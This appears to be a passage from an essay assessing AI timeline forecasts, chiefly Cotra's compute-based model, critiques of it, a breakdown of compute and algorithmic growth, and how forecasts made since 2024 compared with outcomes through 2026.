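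### The superforecasters' numbers

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, did much worse than Cotra. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how efficiently researchers could train image classifiers. Hadshar and the institute then put their forecasts into Cotra's model.

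With the superforecasters' numbers, the chance of enough compute for transformative AI was 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. That put the median several decades after Cotra's. The superforecasters' direct predictions were later still.

Spending made the largest difference. Even at the aggressive end of the tournament's answers, the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost about $70 million, and the cost would then take more than six years to double. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, had already cost more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so they double in less than seven months.

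The forecasters had some excuse, because they answered before ChatGPT came out and before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about GPT-4. But Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that larger models worked better. The tournament's hardware forecasts were also more pessimistic than Cotra's. To get spending right, both groups only had to predict that companies would pay for more of something that was already working, not that there would be a scientific discovery.

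### How much growth comes from better chips?

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It names three sources: more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and chips that are faster and more cost-effective. Because these multiply together, logarithms give each one's share:

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25 percent.

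Chips that do more per dollar therefore account for about a quarter of the growth, and the other three-quarters comes from spending more and training for longer. Adding threefold algorithmic progress brings the growth in effective compute to 15-fold a year:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of training compute | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.49-fold | 25% | about 15% |
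| More spending and longer runs | 3.4-fold | 75% | about 45% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold | – | about 40% |

These shares are approximate because the fivefold growth covers the years since 2020, while the chip figure starts in 2023. At the slower 2006 to 2021 rate of one doubling every 2.46 years, the chips' share of the growth in training compute falls to about 17 percent. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in training costs by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to fivefold, which suggests that the cost figure already includes most of the effect of longer runs.

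Even a perfect forecast of chip prices would have captured only a small part of what drove AI. Over ten years, growth of 1.49-fold a year multiplies computation per dollar by about 54, while fivefold growth a year multiplies training compute by almost 10 million.

Spending can't grow at this pace for long, though. Since 2024, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's new chips must double every year. A share that started at 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Crox expects money to become a limit around 2030, when a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. Epoch AI also expects the trends to last until about then.

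After that, if spending only kept pace with the economy, training compute would grow only slightly faster than chips improve. Effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3), or less if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better methods. Someone who extends today's 15-fold growth into the 2030s could therefore forecast a date that is too early, the opposite of Cotra's mistake.

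### Can the brain tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thought the method would be unreliable even with corrected inputs. In his view, the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because evolution and engineers build things so differently. He also expected a change in methods too abrupt to represent as a smooth rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander compares this with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

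Carl Shulman, another AI forecasting researcher, defended the focus on compute in a comment under the essay. He argued that the computing power available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Compute was therefore probably the larger cause of progress, and forecasters should model it most carefully. Kosoy answered that a steady number of researchers can still produce steadily improving algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't show that labour matters little. The table of growth rates above supports parts of both arguments. Compute accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute, but Cotra was most wrong about the 40 percent that came from researchers.

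The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since with enough doublings any requirement becomes affordable. Alexander replies that AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. In the reconstruction above, falling prices account for about a third of the twelve orders of magnitude, so Nostalgebraist was right that the 2050 date depended heavily on them. They matter much less for a date near 2030. He also briefly noted that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers, a criticism that proved more important.

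Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that they barely affected the answer. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks that take hours to days, lies near the average. Removing all the others hardly changes the date. He admits that this may have been luck.

Critics of his defence replied on LessWrong that averaging helps only when each estimate is a reasonable guess at the same quantity. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has nothing to do with the real answer, the others can't correct for it. On this view, an anchor made up mostly of worms should have raised doubts about how Cotra chose the rest, even if another extreme anchor happened to balance it.

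This is a good objection to treating the spread of the anchors as a measure of uncertainty, but a less convincing argument that Cotra's forecast was worthless. She correctly predicted that progress would come mainly from very expensive training runs. She also separated her model's inputs clearly enough for others to find the bad one and replace it.

They also disagree about whether the change in methods that Yudkowsky expected has happened. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This takes extra computation each time the model runs, but Cotra's forecast counts only training compute. Critics of Alexander note that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress sped up despite the smaller increase. Alexander considers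 the change in methods too small to matter next to twelve orders of magnitude, and others add that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

Alexander's reading is more plausible so far, because reasoning models are still large neural networks that improve with more computation. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but so far not because of the new kind of AI he expected. Predicting that a date will be earlier than 2050 is also easier than giving a full probability distribution.

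### Forecasts since 2024

More recent forecasters had better data than Cotra, and most of them were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
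| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

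The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Less than two years later, it had turned out to be about 28 years too late. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Simple extrapolation would often have done better than these forecasters. In early 2025, they could see that progress had sped up the year before, but not whether it would last. Todd put many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, but AI progress continued at the faster rate. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved.

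Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. In a survey about 2025 reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the actual score was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a test of computer security. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. His examples of slow forecasts mostly concern test scores and revenue, which AI companies were directly trying to improve. One aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*, was a little too fast, as events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described.

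Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. It fitted different curves to each measure and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Epoch AI's index of overall capability rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

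Cotra has since examined a possible second acceleration. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

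The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The numbers are compatible with this. Nine months at the new rate lower log-perplexity by about 0.12. If OpenAI made no progress in two of the four years before the break, it improved by about 0.044 a year in the other two. Making up two lost years at that rate would account for 0.09, or three-quarters of the fall. If the fall mostly reflects one company catching up, it is a poor basis for a new long-run trend.

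nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, made a similar argument in late 2026 about the capability index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because each company led the field after its own speed-up, the two events can look like one trend that keeps accelerating. They may be the same improvement in training, adopted a year apart.

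Loss also misses much of what made recent models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A forecaster who tracked only loss from 2022 to 2025 would have seen slow, steady progress and missed the acceleration that reasoning models brought in 2024.
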